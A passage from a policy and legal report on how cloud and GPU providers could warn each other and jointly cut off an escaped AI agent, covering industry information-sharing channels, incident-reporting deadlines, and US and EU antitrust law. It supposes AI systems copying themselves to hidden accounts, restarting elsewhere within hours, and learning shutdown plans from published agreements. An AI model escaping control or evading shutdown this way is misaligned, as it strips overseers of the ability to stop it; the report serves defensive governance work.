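an identifier on both lists ends up as the same value, and with suitable mathematics neither company can read the rest of the other's list. The method finds only exact matches, so a single different character in a company name would defeat it. A dishonest provider could also add guesses to its list to find out whether certain companies were its rival's customers.

### Who could pass on a warning?

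A provider with something to send needs an incident channel, which is an agreed and authenticated route for urgent warnings between organizations. Authentication matters because anyone who could forge a warning could get an innocent customer cut off. An agent with access to a developer's email could also send a false all-clear.

Several organizations already exchange information about AI or cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, is the most relevant because its members discuss dangerous models. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants in its exchange: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include the owners of the three best-known hyperscalers but no GPU cloud. The forum wants to add other frontier AI companies, but these would not necessarily include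 companies that only rent out chips.

According to the *FMF Information Sharing* page, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that lets them share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The last category includes a model's ability to act autonomously, so it could probably cover a warning about an escaped system. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

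The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. Permitted uses include improving threat detection and preparing incident response plans. Cutting off a customer is not listed separately, so a member's lawyers might have to decide during an emergency whether one of the listed uses covers it.

The agreement is also not designed for speed. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as a continuous activity, separate from incident response, which happens in real time and is led by the affected developer. Its examples of outside helpers include lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, but not the cloud providers that host the developer's model.

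In April 2026, members used the forum for something closer to a joint search for harmful customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on theirs without permission. This shows that rivals can exchange information about abuse of their services when the abuse hurts all of them. A GPU cloud that hosts another company's agent would not have the same commercial reason to take part. Rival companies have exchanged signals about harmful users or content for longer through standing coalitions such as GIFCT, which covers terrorism, and Lantern, which covers child abuse.

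### Cybersecurity channels

Many US industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies tell each other about cyberattacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the work jointly to Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House cyber director's office. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

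IT-ISAC, the IT industry's own center, had argued for using existing centers instead in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. This would avoid recruiting members and building trust from scratch, and a GPU cloud could in principle join as an IT company. But ISACs mainly circulate information that helps members defend themselves, such as the addresses an attack is coming from. A member might use this to find a suspicious account, but the center could not make the member close it.

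CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative might be better placed to relay warnings. It brings government agencies together with private companies, including the large cloud providers, to prepare for and respond to cyberattacks. Its AI playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily send CISA information about AI-related security incidents and how CISA can pass it on. A hyperscaler could therefore alert CISA, which could alert a GPU cloud that the hyperscaler had never dealt with. This would work only if CISA had a contact there who answered at night and everyone accepted that a runaway AI system was a cybersecurity incident.

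CISA's role in AI has since become less certain. In October 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that public discussion of the group hadn't mentioned CISA. Experts told him that leaving CISA out could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators. By contrast, a report covered by Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, had urged the government in August to give CISA the lead in protecting AI models and data centers.

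The one new exchange the government set up in 2026 deals with software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, called for a voluntary clearinghouse to find these flaws and coordinate repairs. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the resulting group connected leading AI developers, including some that release their models openly, with providers of essential services. These contacts could be useful in an emergency, but the order is about software that AI might help someone attack and contains nothing about shutting down an AI system.

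A private alternative appeared soon after the Hugging Face incident, when NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). The alliance had more than 120 members by early August (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*). It plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange for information about threats from AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

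NVIDIA supplies the chips that many GPU clouds rent out, so its alliance might reach companies that the Frontier Model Forum does not. But a warning from Anthropic or OpenAI would then have to pass from the Forum to the alliance. Somebody would need to belong to both, or the two organizations would need to agree in advance on how to pass warnings along.

### Why incident-reporting laws are too slow

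California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents. The laws do not require a developer to warn the other companies that host its model. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as a one-way flow, usually from a company to an authority.

The deadlines are also much too long for a termination. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. The table compares these deadlines with the restart times estimated earlier. Its last column shows how many actions an agent would take in each period at the July incident's average pace of about 160 an hour.

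| Period | Length | Actions at the July pace |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with accounts and weights ready | 15 minutes | About 40 |
| Restart from nothing | 2 hours | About 330 |
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | About 3,900 |
| New York | 72 hours | About 11,700 |
| California, other incidents | 15 days | About 58,700 |

Even California's emergency deadline is 12 times as long as the slower restart. The reporting periods also start only when the developer learns of the incident, which may be days after it began. In the customer-run case, the first company to notice something wrong might be a GPU cloud, which would have no duty to report it because both laws apply to developers.

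Shorter deadlines would not necessarily solve this. The Frontier Model Forum argues that reports will be unreliable if companies must file them before they have had time to analyze an incident. This is a reasonable objection to a rule meant to inform regulators, but a warning to other hosts has to go out before the analysis is complete. The warning might contain only an account number, a payment card and a sentence about what the system was doing.

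The forum also warns that companies will share less information if sharing it can trigger a duty to report. A developer might delay telling its hosts about a possible escape because the message would show when it first knew. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by stating that a precautionary warning does not by itself start the reporting period.

### The proposal for a direct line

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is mostly about how developers could restrict or withdraw a model after release. An appendix, which draws on unpublished work by Heim, contains an early proposal for reaching the companies that host AI systems, a "phone line" between compute providers and the government or law enforcement. Officials would use the line to alert a provider, and would also need the power to shut off misuse of AI models.

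They paired this with a shared playbook for developers, regulators and providers. For each kind of incident, it would set out what information each party has, what it can do, how decisions are made and when the parties must inform each other. That last requirement would give providers a duty to warn, which none of the voluntary exchanges imposes.

Nothing the US government has announced since then amounts to such a line, and the June 2026 order did not create one. The task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, according to EconoTimes, but the group's November meeting was about encouraging infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks and about standards for developers. Officials can still contact a provider's legal department or abuse desk, as they do in ordinary criminal cases, but they would have to contact each company separately.

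A phone line would also not tell providers that they host the same system. O'Brien and colleagues note that officials would need computer forensics to trace an incident to the provider hosting the model. To find a hidden copy, officials might have to ask every provider to search for the same few details. If one official called 20 providers and spent ten minutes with each, the last would hear more than three hours after the first, and by then a system that takes two hours to restart could be running somewhere else. Messaging all 20 at once would remove that delay if each had someone on duty who could recognize the message as genuine and search the customer records immediately.

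## Would an agreement to shut off a customer break antitrust law?

If 20 providers receive the same warning and agree on a time to cut the system off together, that would be, under US law, an agreement among competitors to stop selling to a customer. Good motives do not make such an agreement legal. Any one of the providers could drop the same customer on its own with little antitrust risk, so the legal position depends mostly on how the providers reach their decisions and on who the customer is.

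### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". To win a case, a plaintiff has to prove that separate parties made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Courts added the requirement of unreasonableness because every commercial contract restrains trade a little. For example, a provider that promises 32 chips to one customer cannot rent them to another.

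Courts have two main tests of reasonableness. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement without hearing a justification, because such agreements rarely help competition. The standard examples are price fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that US courts decide most antitrust cases this way. Courts sometimes take a "quick look" instead, when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see the harm.

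The choice of test often decides the case. Under the per se rule, providers could not defend the agreement by showing that it had stopped an attack on hospitals. The customer's lawyers would therefore try to classify the shutdown as a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with a particular party, or as an output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce or sell less. Courts have condemned both kinds of agreement per se.

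### When is a joint refusal a group boycott?

In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act forbids a group boycott even if the victim is too small to matter to the economy. Klor's, a small appliance shop in San Francisco, claimed that Broadway-Hale, a department store chain with a branch next door, had conspired with ten national manufacturers and their distributors to stop supplying it, or to supply it only on worse terms. The defendants replied that hundreds of other shops sold appliances, and the lower courts dismissed the case as a private quarrel before the Supreme Court reversed them.

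Taken alone, this decision is bad for providers. A firm cut off by two GPU clouds would not need to show harm to the wider market, and the clouds could not defend themselves by showing that the firm could rent chips elsewhere. But the Court distinguished the case from one trader refusing to deal with another. The alleged boycott also clearly benefited the store next door commercially.

The U.S. Supreme Court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers, had expelled Pacific without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the yearly rebates, about $10,000. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Most of the earlier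 per se cases had involved companies, often dominant ones, that cut a competitor off from supplies or customers it needed. The missing hearing made no difference, because the fairness of the procedure does not affect whether an action is a per se violation.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of fewer than 100 dentists in Indiana had agreed not to send patients' x-rays to insurers, which wanted the x-rays so they could check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat this as a per se boycott, because the per se rule had generally applied to companies with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists had no such aim, so the Court used the rule of reason. They still lost, because they had withheld a service that their customers wanted, and insurers in two areas had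 been unable to get x-rays for years. Since the harm had actually happened, the Court did not need a detailed study of the market.

The later cases help cloud providers, since most customers that lose control of an AI agent do not compete with them. But the table shows that the antitrust risk depends heavily on which customer is shut off.

| Shutdown | Does the target compete with a provider or its partner? | Could the target rent elsewhere? | Likely test |
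|---|---|---|---|
| Three hyperscalers cut off a leading developer | Yes, they sell or invest in rival models | Not on the same scale | Serious risk of the per se rule |
| Two GPU clouds cut off a mid-sized firm that has lost control of its agent | Usually not | Yes, unless many others join in | Rule of reason |
| Ten providers close accounts that hidden copies opened | No real business owns the accounts | Yes, under new names | Rule of reason, if anyone sues |

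In the third case, the most likely plaintiff is an innocent customer whose details happened to match. Under *Klor's*, being small would not prevent that customer from suing.

### Which justifications count?

The rule of reason excludes some defenses that might seem reasonable, including the argument that competition endangers the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its 69,000 members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether it was true. Congress had already judged that competition serves the public, and the Court thought that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.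 An engineer who independently chose not to discuss fees would not have broken the law.

Providers could run into the same problem if they defended a pact by arguing that, without it, some rival would take the dangerous customer's money. That implies competition makes providers careless, which is close to what the engineers said. Providers would do better to argue that the shutdown improves their service. Removing an agent that is breaking into other tenants' accounts makes the cloud more secure for every customer. This argument is weaker for an agent that attacks hospitals but leaves the cloud's own customers alone, even though that agent may be more dangerous to the public.

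A footnote in the engineers' case offers some help. According to the footnote, courts have upheld marketing restraints related to product safety if they did not harm competition and reasonably served to protect the public or to protect the seller from liability. However, the case it cites concerned one manufacturer of hair products that controlled where its dealer could resell them, not rivals acting together.

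Showing that the customer was breaking the law would also not be enough. The dentists claimed that the insurers' use of x-rays was illegal in Indiana. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the illegality of a practice does not by itself justify collusion among competitors to prevent it.

Providers might argue instead that they had no commercial motive. A footnote in *Klor's* describes the Sherman Act as aimed primarily at combinations with commercial objectives. The law review note *A Market Power Test for Noncommercial Boycotts* reports that some critics wanted to exempt boycotts with social or political aims, or at least to judge them under the rule of reason. In *Missouri v. NOW*, a federal appeals court exempted a political boycott in which a women's rights organization had urged groups not to hold conventions in states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. The comparison is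 weak because cloud providers would be companies refusing to sell in their own market.

### Is a shutdown like a pause?

Proposals that rival AI developers pause their work together have led legal writers to pay more attention to output restrictions in AI. The most detailed is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), which Felstead summarizes. Under their proposal, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops working on it. Other developers are notified and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what obliges developers to pause.

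| Version | What obliges developers to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Nearest equivalent for providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Little, because there is no agreement | A warning, then separate decisions |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Real, but with an argument for the rule of reason | A neutral body that triggers the shutdown |
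| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable, since courts ordinarily condemn output restrictions per se | A binding pact |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for complying | A government order |

Comparing a joint shutoff to a joint pause by developers helps show when an agreement exists, but it helps less in judging whether the agreement is unreasonable. Developers that pause together all stop producing something, which is almost exactly an output restriction, whereas providers that terminate one customer can rent the same chips to someone else the next day. A GPU cloud with 10,000 chips that takes back 32 idles 0.32% of its stock until it finds another customer.

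The incentives also differ. A pause would let every participant out of an expensive race, so a court would have good reason to suspect that the participants were colluding and using safety as an excuse. A provider that terminates a paying customer, by contrast, usually just loses the revenue.

These differences shrink when the target is a leading developer. If three hyperscalers shut off its model, they would take a popular product away from many thousands of businesses, some of which would switch to models that the hyperscalers own or have invested in. The longer this lasted, the more it would look like rivals suppressing a competitor's output. The providers could reduce the antitrust risk by having the termination lapse after, say, 72 hours unless each separately decided to renew it.

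Felstead also notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. A joint shutdown of an AI system would be new to them, so providers could reasonably argue that the rule shouldn't apply. However, they would be making that argument as defendants after the shutdown.

### How AWS cut off Parler

A conspiracy claim fails unless the plaintiff can prove an agreement. In January 2021, a customer accused AWS of conspiring to shut it off but could not prove it.

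Parler was a social network popular with conservatives that reported 15 million accounts. It had rented its computing from AWS since 2018. AWS claimed it had complained repeatedly to Parler about posts inciting violence. On January 6, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, and two days later Twitter banned Trump. Parler reported a 355% increase in installations and acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On January 9, AWS gave notice that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, and Parler went offline that night. Google and Apple had removed Parler's app from their stores that weekend.

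Parler sued AWS on January 11. Besides contract and interference claims, it alleged that AWS had conspired to reduce competition for Twitter's benefit. It mainly argued that AWS had punished Parler but not Twitter, even though users of both sites behaved the same way.

In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service. Judge Barbara Rothstein found no evidence that AWS and Twitter had acted together "intentionally—or even at all". An AWS executive had sworn that AWS had a policy of never discussing one customer with another and that, to the executive's knowledge, it had never discussed Parler with Twitter. AWS also could not have suspended Twitter's main service, because it had not yet started hosting that service under the agreement the two companies signed in December 2020.

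The January 21 ruling decided only whether AWS had to restore hosting while the case continued. Parler had not yet had discovery, when each side must hand over internal documents. In March, Parler dropped the federal suit and sued AWS in state court instead, so nobody tested the conspiracy claim against AWS's emails.

Parler had told the court that the suspension threatened it with extinction, but it found other hosts. Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle*, reported on the day of the ruling that Parler was using a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones website. In mid-February it returned as a working social network on the servers of SkySilk, a small US hosting company. A commentator on Eric Goldman's blog, in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, noted that Parler had apparently found another host, but that losing the major companies still made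 it much harder to reach people.

The Parler case shows that a hyperscaler can drop a customer quickly without antitrust liability when it decides alone. But AWS's best evidence was that it had not talked to the alleged conspirator about Parler, and providers that warn each other about a dangerous system could not give the same testimony.

### Sharing a warning while each provider decides alone

In the design that requires the least coordination, a provider that discovers a dangerous system tells the others, and each then decides what to do under its own terms of service. The providers have agreed to exchange information, but they have not agreed to refuse anyone service. Courts usually judge such exchanges under the rule of reason.

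One old precedent, *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), is favorable. The Supreme Court allowed cement makers to tell each other about contractors who were abusing fixed-price contracts to get more cement than they were entitled to. The makers also exchanged the names of customers who were behind on their bills, but had not agreed on how to treat those customers.

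The antitrust risk of a warning depends partly on what it contains. Felstead lists future prices, product strategies and customer-specific data as sensitive information that could help competitors collude. Madhavi Singh, writing on the antitrust site ProMarket in 2026, notes that the Justice Department regards an exchange of information as a possible violation even if no price fixing follows. Singh was writing about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to a powerful model to find security flaws. A warning would be fairly safe if it included only the details needed to find the account and left out what the customer pays and when its contract ends.

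The larger risk is that a court will infer an agreement from what the providers do next. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy without direct evidence that they had agreed with each other. A warning that listed eight providers and proposed a 2 p.m. cut-off could likewise be used as evidence of an agreement.

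Similar behavior does not by itself prove an agreement, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted in Parler's case. Twenty providers might all close an account within ten minutes because the warning alarmed each of them. To show this later, each would need a short record of its own reasons, written at the time. If one provider received the warning and kept the customer, that would be good evidence that the others had been free to choose, although its decision might also have caused the shutdown to fail.

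### Common criteria with separate decisions

Providers could also agree in advance on what makes a system dangerous enough to terminate, for example that it has copied itself to accounts its operator did not open. Because this agreement would cover the criteria but not the refusal to serve a customer, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, as courts usually do to industry standards.

The agreement's legality would depend most on whether a member could keep serving a customer that met the shutoff criteria. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) shows the risk if it could not. A heater manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that these allegations described a per se violation; the association's product testing alone would have been much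 easier to defend.

Who writes the criteria also matters. If the hyperscalers adopted a rule that only openly released models could break, the rule would favor the closed models they sell, and a developer of open models could present it as evidence of an anticompetitive purpose.

A published promise might also create an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Felstead thinks that a promise merely to stop competing might count as unilateral, but that assisting the project would presumably require the other company's consent and so might create an agreement.

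A provider could announce that it will terminate any account within 15 minutes of a credible warning. Varian's model supports visible commitments like this one. But if each provider makes its promise conditional on the others doing the same, the announcements start to look like the offers and acceptances that form an agreement.

### A neutral body that triggers the shutdown

In this design, the providers don't contract with each other. Each signs its own contract with an independent organization and promises to terminate an account when the organization tells it to. Felstead doubts that a similar arrangement between developers and a mutual auditor would avoid Section 1, because one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's work. But an independent auditor applying objective tests would support an argument that the rule of reason should apply.

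A court would probably also find an agreement among the providers, since each would sign expecting the others to sign. That finding would be especially likely if the providers controlled the organization. The Supreme Court held in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010) that separate competitors do not escape Section 1 by making decisions through a jointly owned company.

The closest precedent is *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), which the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in its opinion on the stationery cooperative. The exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a nonmember broker, without giving him notice, a reason or a hearing. Because the exchange was so dominant, this would have been a per se violation unless securities law provided an immunity. That law allowed the exchange to police its members, but only if it used fair procedures. Cloud providers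 have no comparable law to rely on, so a body that could cut a company off from most of the world's AI chips would be in a weaker legal position than the exchange.

The answer depends on who appoints and pays the organization's staff, how much of the market its members control, and whether those members may refuse its instructions. Advance notice to the customer could alert the system to the shutoff. A prompt review afterward would not settle the antitrust question, but it could help show that the providers were not using safety as a pretext to exclude a competitor.

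Shared lists of spammers provide a partial real-world test. The nonprofit Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) kept a list of mail servers that it linked to spam, and internet providers that subscribed could block email from them. In the summer of 2000, the research firm Harris Interactive sued MAPS, AOL, Microsoft, Qwest and other subscribers (IT World Canada, *Research firm sues AOL and Microsoft over spam accusation*). A judge refused to order MAPS to remove Harris from the list immediately (Schonwald, 2000, *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case*). That November, another court temporarily barred MAPS from listing the servers of Exactis, a bulk email company (Internet News, 2000, *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS*).

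MAPS reached an agreement with Harris in August 2001. A week later it settled with the hosting company Media3 and took Media3's servers off the list, according to Internet News' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001). A former MAPS associate wrote on Spam Resource (2001) that the group had hoped to be sued so that courts would confirm the right to block email, but mostly failed to get such precedents. These disputes therefore provide little guidance on whether a shared blocklist is a group boycott, but they show that a company on such a list may sue the subscribers as well as the organization that runs it.

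### A binding pact with penalties

The last design is clearly an agreement, because it is a contract in which each provider promises the others that it will terminate compute when it receives a valid warning and pay a penalty if it does not.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that the features that make a pause effective also prove a potentially illegal agreement. He lists commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection. In a pact among providers, these would be the 15-minute deadline, the warning message, the proof that the machines had stopped and the fine. A plaintiff's lawyer could establish the agreement from the contract alone.

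This argument is strongest for developers that pause together, because a court applying the per se rule would need little more than proof of the agreement to find a violation. If providers terminate a customer that competes with none of them, the plaintiff still has to show that the agreement was unreasonable. A written contract might even help the providers if it covered only defined emergencies, expired quickly and kept prices out of the discussions, because it would leave a more reassuring record than hurried phone calls among competitors.

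Penalties make the pact harder to defend. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), clothing designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They ran their own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. The designers said they were fighting piracy, but the Supreme Court condemned the scheme and objected to a private group acting as lawmaker and judge for its industry. Cloud providers would have a far better reason, but their pact would have a similar structure. If the others punished a holdout by refusing to do business with it, the pact would also create a second boycott, against a competitor.

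### European Union law

Many providers also sell in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement, so providers that share a warning and then decide separately could face more risk in Europe. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting at which competitors exchanged information could be enough to establish a concerted practice.

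Article 101(3) contains a general exemption for agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving these benefits, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

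Providers might meet the first two conditions by showing that the shutdown made cloud services safer for customers. The third would be easier to meet under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because the weakest-link rule arguably makes a common deadline indispensable. The fourth would be hardest to meet if the hyperscalers together removed a major competitor to their own models.

The European Commission has accepted benefits to society as a whole as grounds for exempting an agreement. Its *CECED* decision, published in 2000, exempted an agreement by washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission considered the reduction in pollution as well as buyers' lower electricity bills. However, that agreement applied to a type of product and did not single out a customer.

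Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, because the Commission no longer routinely approves agreements in advance. A company that gets it wrong risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### What a lawsuit could cost

In the United States, the cost of losing an antitrust suit can deter providers even if they would probably win. A private plaintiff that proves an antitrust violation recovers three times its losses. If providers wrongly cut off a company and cost it $20 million, they would owe $60 million plus legal fees. The plaintiff could collect all of it from any one of them, even a GPU cloud that hosted a twentieth of the system, and federal antitrust law gives that provider no right to make the others pay their share.

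Informal assurances from the federal government would not remove this risk. Felstead points out that state attorneys general can bring their own cases and do not have to follow federal enforcement policy. For example, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that a group of states continued the case against the ticket seller Live Nation after the Justice Department settled, and that a jury found in April that the company had violated antitrust law. The acting head of the department's antitrust division said that his staff discussed collaboration among AI companies every day. He was open to "creative solutions" but also wanted to crack down on unlawful cooperation.

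There is also little official guidance. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and only began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Felstead believes that most safety collaborations would survive a legal challenge, but that companies may avoid them anyway because of the expense and uncertainty. A provider's lawyer with 15 minutes to approve a joint shutdown would have even more reason to advise the company to decide alone.

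## Can a legal exemption or a government order take the place of an agreement?

Legislation could make that lawyer's decision easier in two ways. It could exempt a joint shutdown from antitrust law, so that the providers could agree on one openly. Or it could let the government order each provider to act, so that they wouldn't need an agreement. US law already has two exemptions that might apply, though Congress wrote them with hackers and military supplies in mind. In June 2026 the government got two models withdrawn from several clouds with an order to their developer.

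### The exemption for cyberthreats

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies do not violate federal or state antitrust law when they share signs of a cyberattack or techniques for stopping one. The exemption also covers helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat.

The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition does not require a human attacker, so an AI agent's intrusion into hospital computer systems should count.

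A hidden copy that has attacked nobody is a harder case, and the answer may depend on where its weights came from. If the system copied them from a developer's computers without permission, it breached the confidentiality of the developer's data, and the providers could treat the copy as part of that attack. If it downloaded an openly released model and rented chips under an invented name, it stole nothing and probably broke the provider's terms of service, but the act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The act also offers little help against a system that does harm without hacking, for example by manipulating a financial market through accounts it opened legitimately.

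The main difficulty for a joint shutdown is that the act does not permit certain conduct, including price fixing, dividing up markets, "boycotting" and exchanging customer lists. The act does not define boycotting, and a terminated customer would argue that an agreed 2 p.m. cut-off is a boycott. The providers would answer that they were mitigating an attack, which the act expressly protects, and that boycotting means shutting a business out of a market. Their answer is more persuasive for a temporary stop than for a lasting refusal to serve the customer.

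| What the providers do | Does the 2015 exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| A sends B the payment card and login address of an agent that is attacking hospitals | Very likely |
| B finds the same card in its records and closes the account on its own decision | Yes for the warning; B's own decision hardly needs an exemption |
| A, B and C agree to stop the agent at 2 p.m. | Arguable, as either mitigation or a boycott |
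| A, B and C agree never to serve the customer again | Probably not |
| A, B and C exchange full customer lists to look for more copies | No |
| A warns B about an openly released model that has attacked nobody | Doubtful |

Without the exemption, a court would judge an agreement under the Sherman Act, as if the 2015 act did not exist. Losing the exemption would not itself make the agreement illegal.

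The act also protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems and sharing information properly, but it does not protect the shutdown itself. If a provider shut down a customer's machines by mistake, the customer could still sue for breach of contract. Providers would be in a stronger legal position if they froze the machines and kept the data, because the act's definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys or substantially harms other people's systems or data without their consent.

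As of early December 2026, the act was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress extended it again. It had lapsed for about six weeks in October and November 2025, during a government shutdown. Exchanges made before an expiry stay protected, but the act would not cover warnings sent afterward, so it is a poor basis for a permanent arrangement.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

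The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers to direct industry for national defense. Section 708 allows competitors to make a "voluntary agreement" under government supervision. A company that acts within such an agreement has a defense to lawsuits under federal antitrust law or a similar state law. It also has a defense to a breach-of-contract claim if it broke the contract mainly because it was carrying out the agreement during an emergency. The 2015 act has no such contract defense, and a customer cut off in the middle of a paid contract would probably sue for breach first.

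Section 708 also has no list of forbidden conduct like the one in the 2015 act. It relies on government approval instead, and getting that takes several steps:

1. The president, or a senior official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or to preparations for it. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agent loose in the power grid or in hospitals could qualify.
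2. The sponsoring agency calls the companies together to develop the agreement. It normally has to announce the meeting at least a week ahead and let interested people attend, although it can close a session that deals with sensitive matters. A government official chairs, and the agency keeps a full transcript.
3. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
4. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), finds that a less anticompetitive agreement, or none at all, could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement can then take effect, and it lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

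Such agreements can take months to make, even in an emergency. On March 27, 2020, President Trump delegated the power to make them for the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on May 21, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on August 17. This took 143 days from the delegation, even though almost everyone wanted more masks and ventilators. The agreement was only a framework, so the companies needed further "plans of action" for particular supplies, and the first of these came months later.

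The section 708 procedure can be completed before an emergency, and it would have to be, because it is too slow to use against an AI system that restarts in two hours. The Energy Department began using the section in 2025 to organize companies in the nuclear fuel industry. Homeland Security could similarly sponsor an agreement among cloud providers now and have the attorney general approve a plan of action that fixed the trigger, the deadline and the form of the warning. During an incident, the providers would only have to carry out the plan. Section 708 is also permanent, unlike many of the Defense Production Act's other powers, which expire unless Congress renews them.

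One disadvantage is that a capable system could learn from the published agreement how the providers planned to stop it, so the drafters would have to put sensitive details, such as the contact list, in an unpublished part. A customer could also still sue, and the provider would have to prove that it had kept to the agreement. The defense would fail if the customer showed that the provider had acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. This would matter most if the hyperscalers used the agreement against a developer whose models compete with theirs. The agreement would also bind only the companies that chose to join it.

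### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC could help without new legislation. In February 2026 they asked for views on replacing the withdrawn guidelines on collaboration among competitors. New guidelines could include a worked example of an emergency shutdown, but they would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. In 2014 the same agencies announced that properly designed sharing of cyberthreat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, yet Congress still passed a statutory exemption for such sharing the following year.

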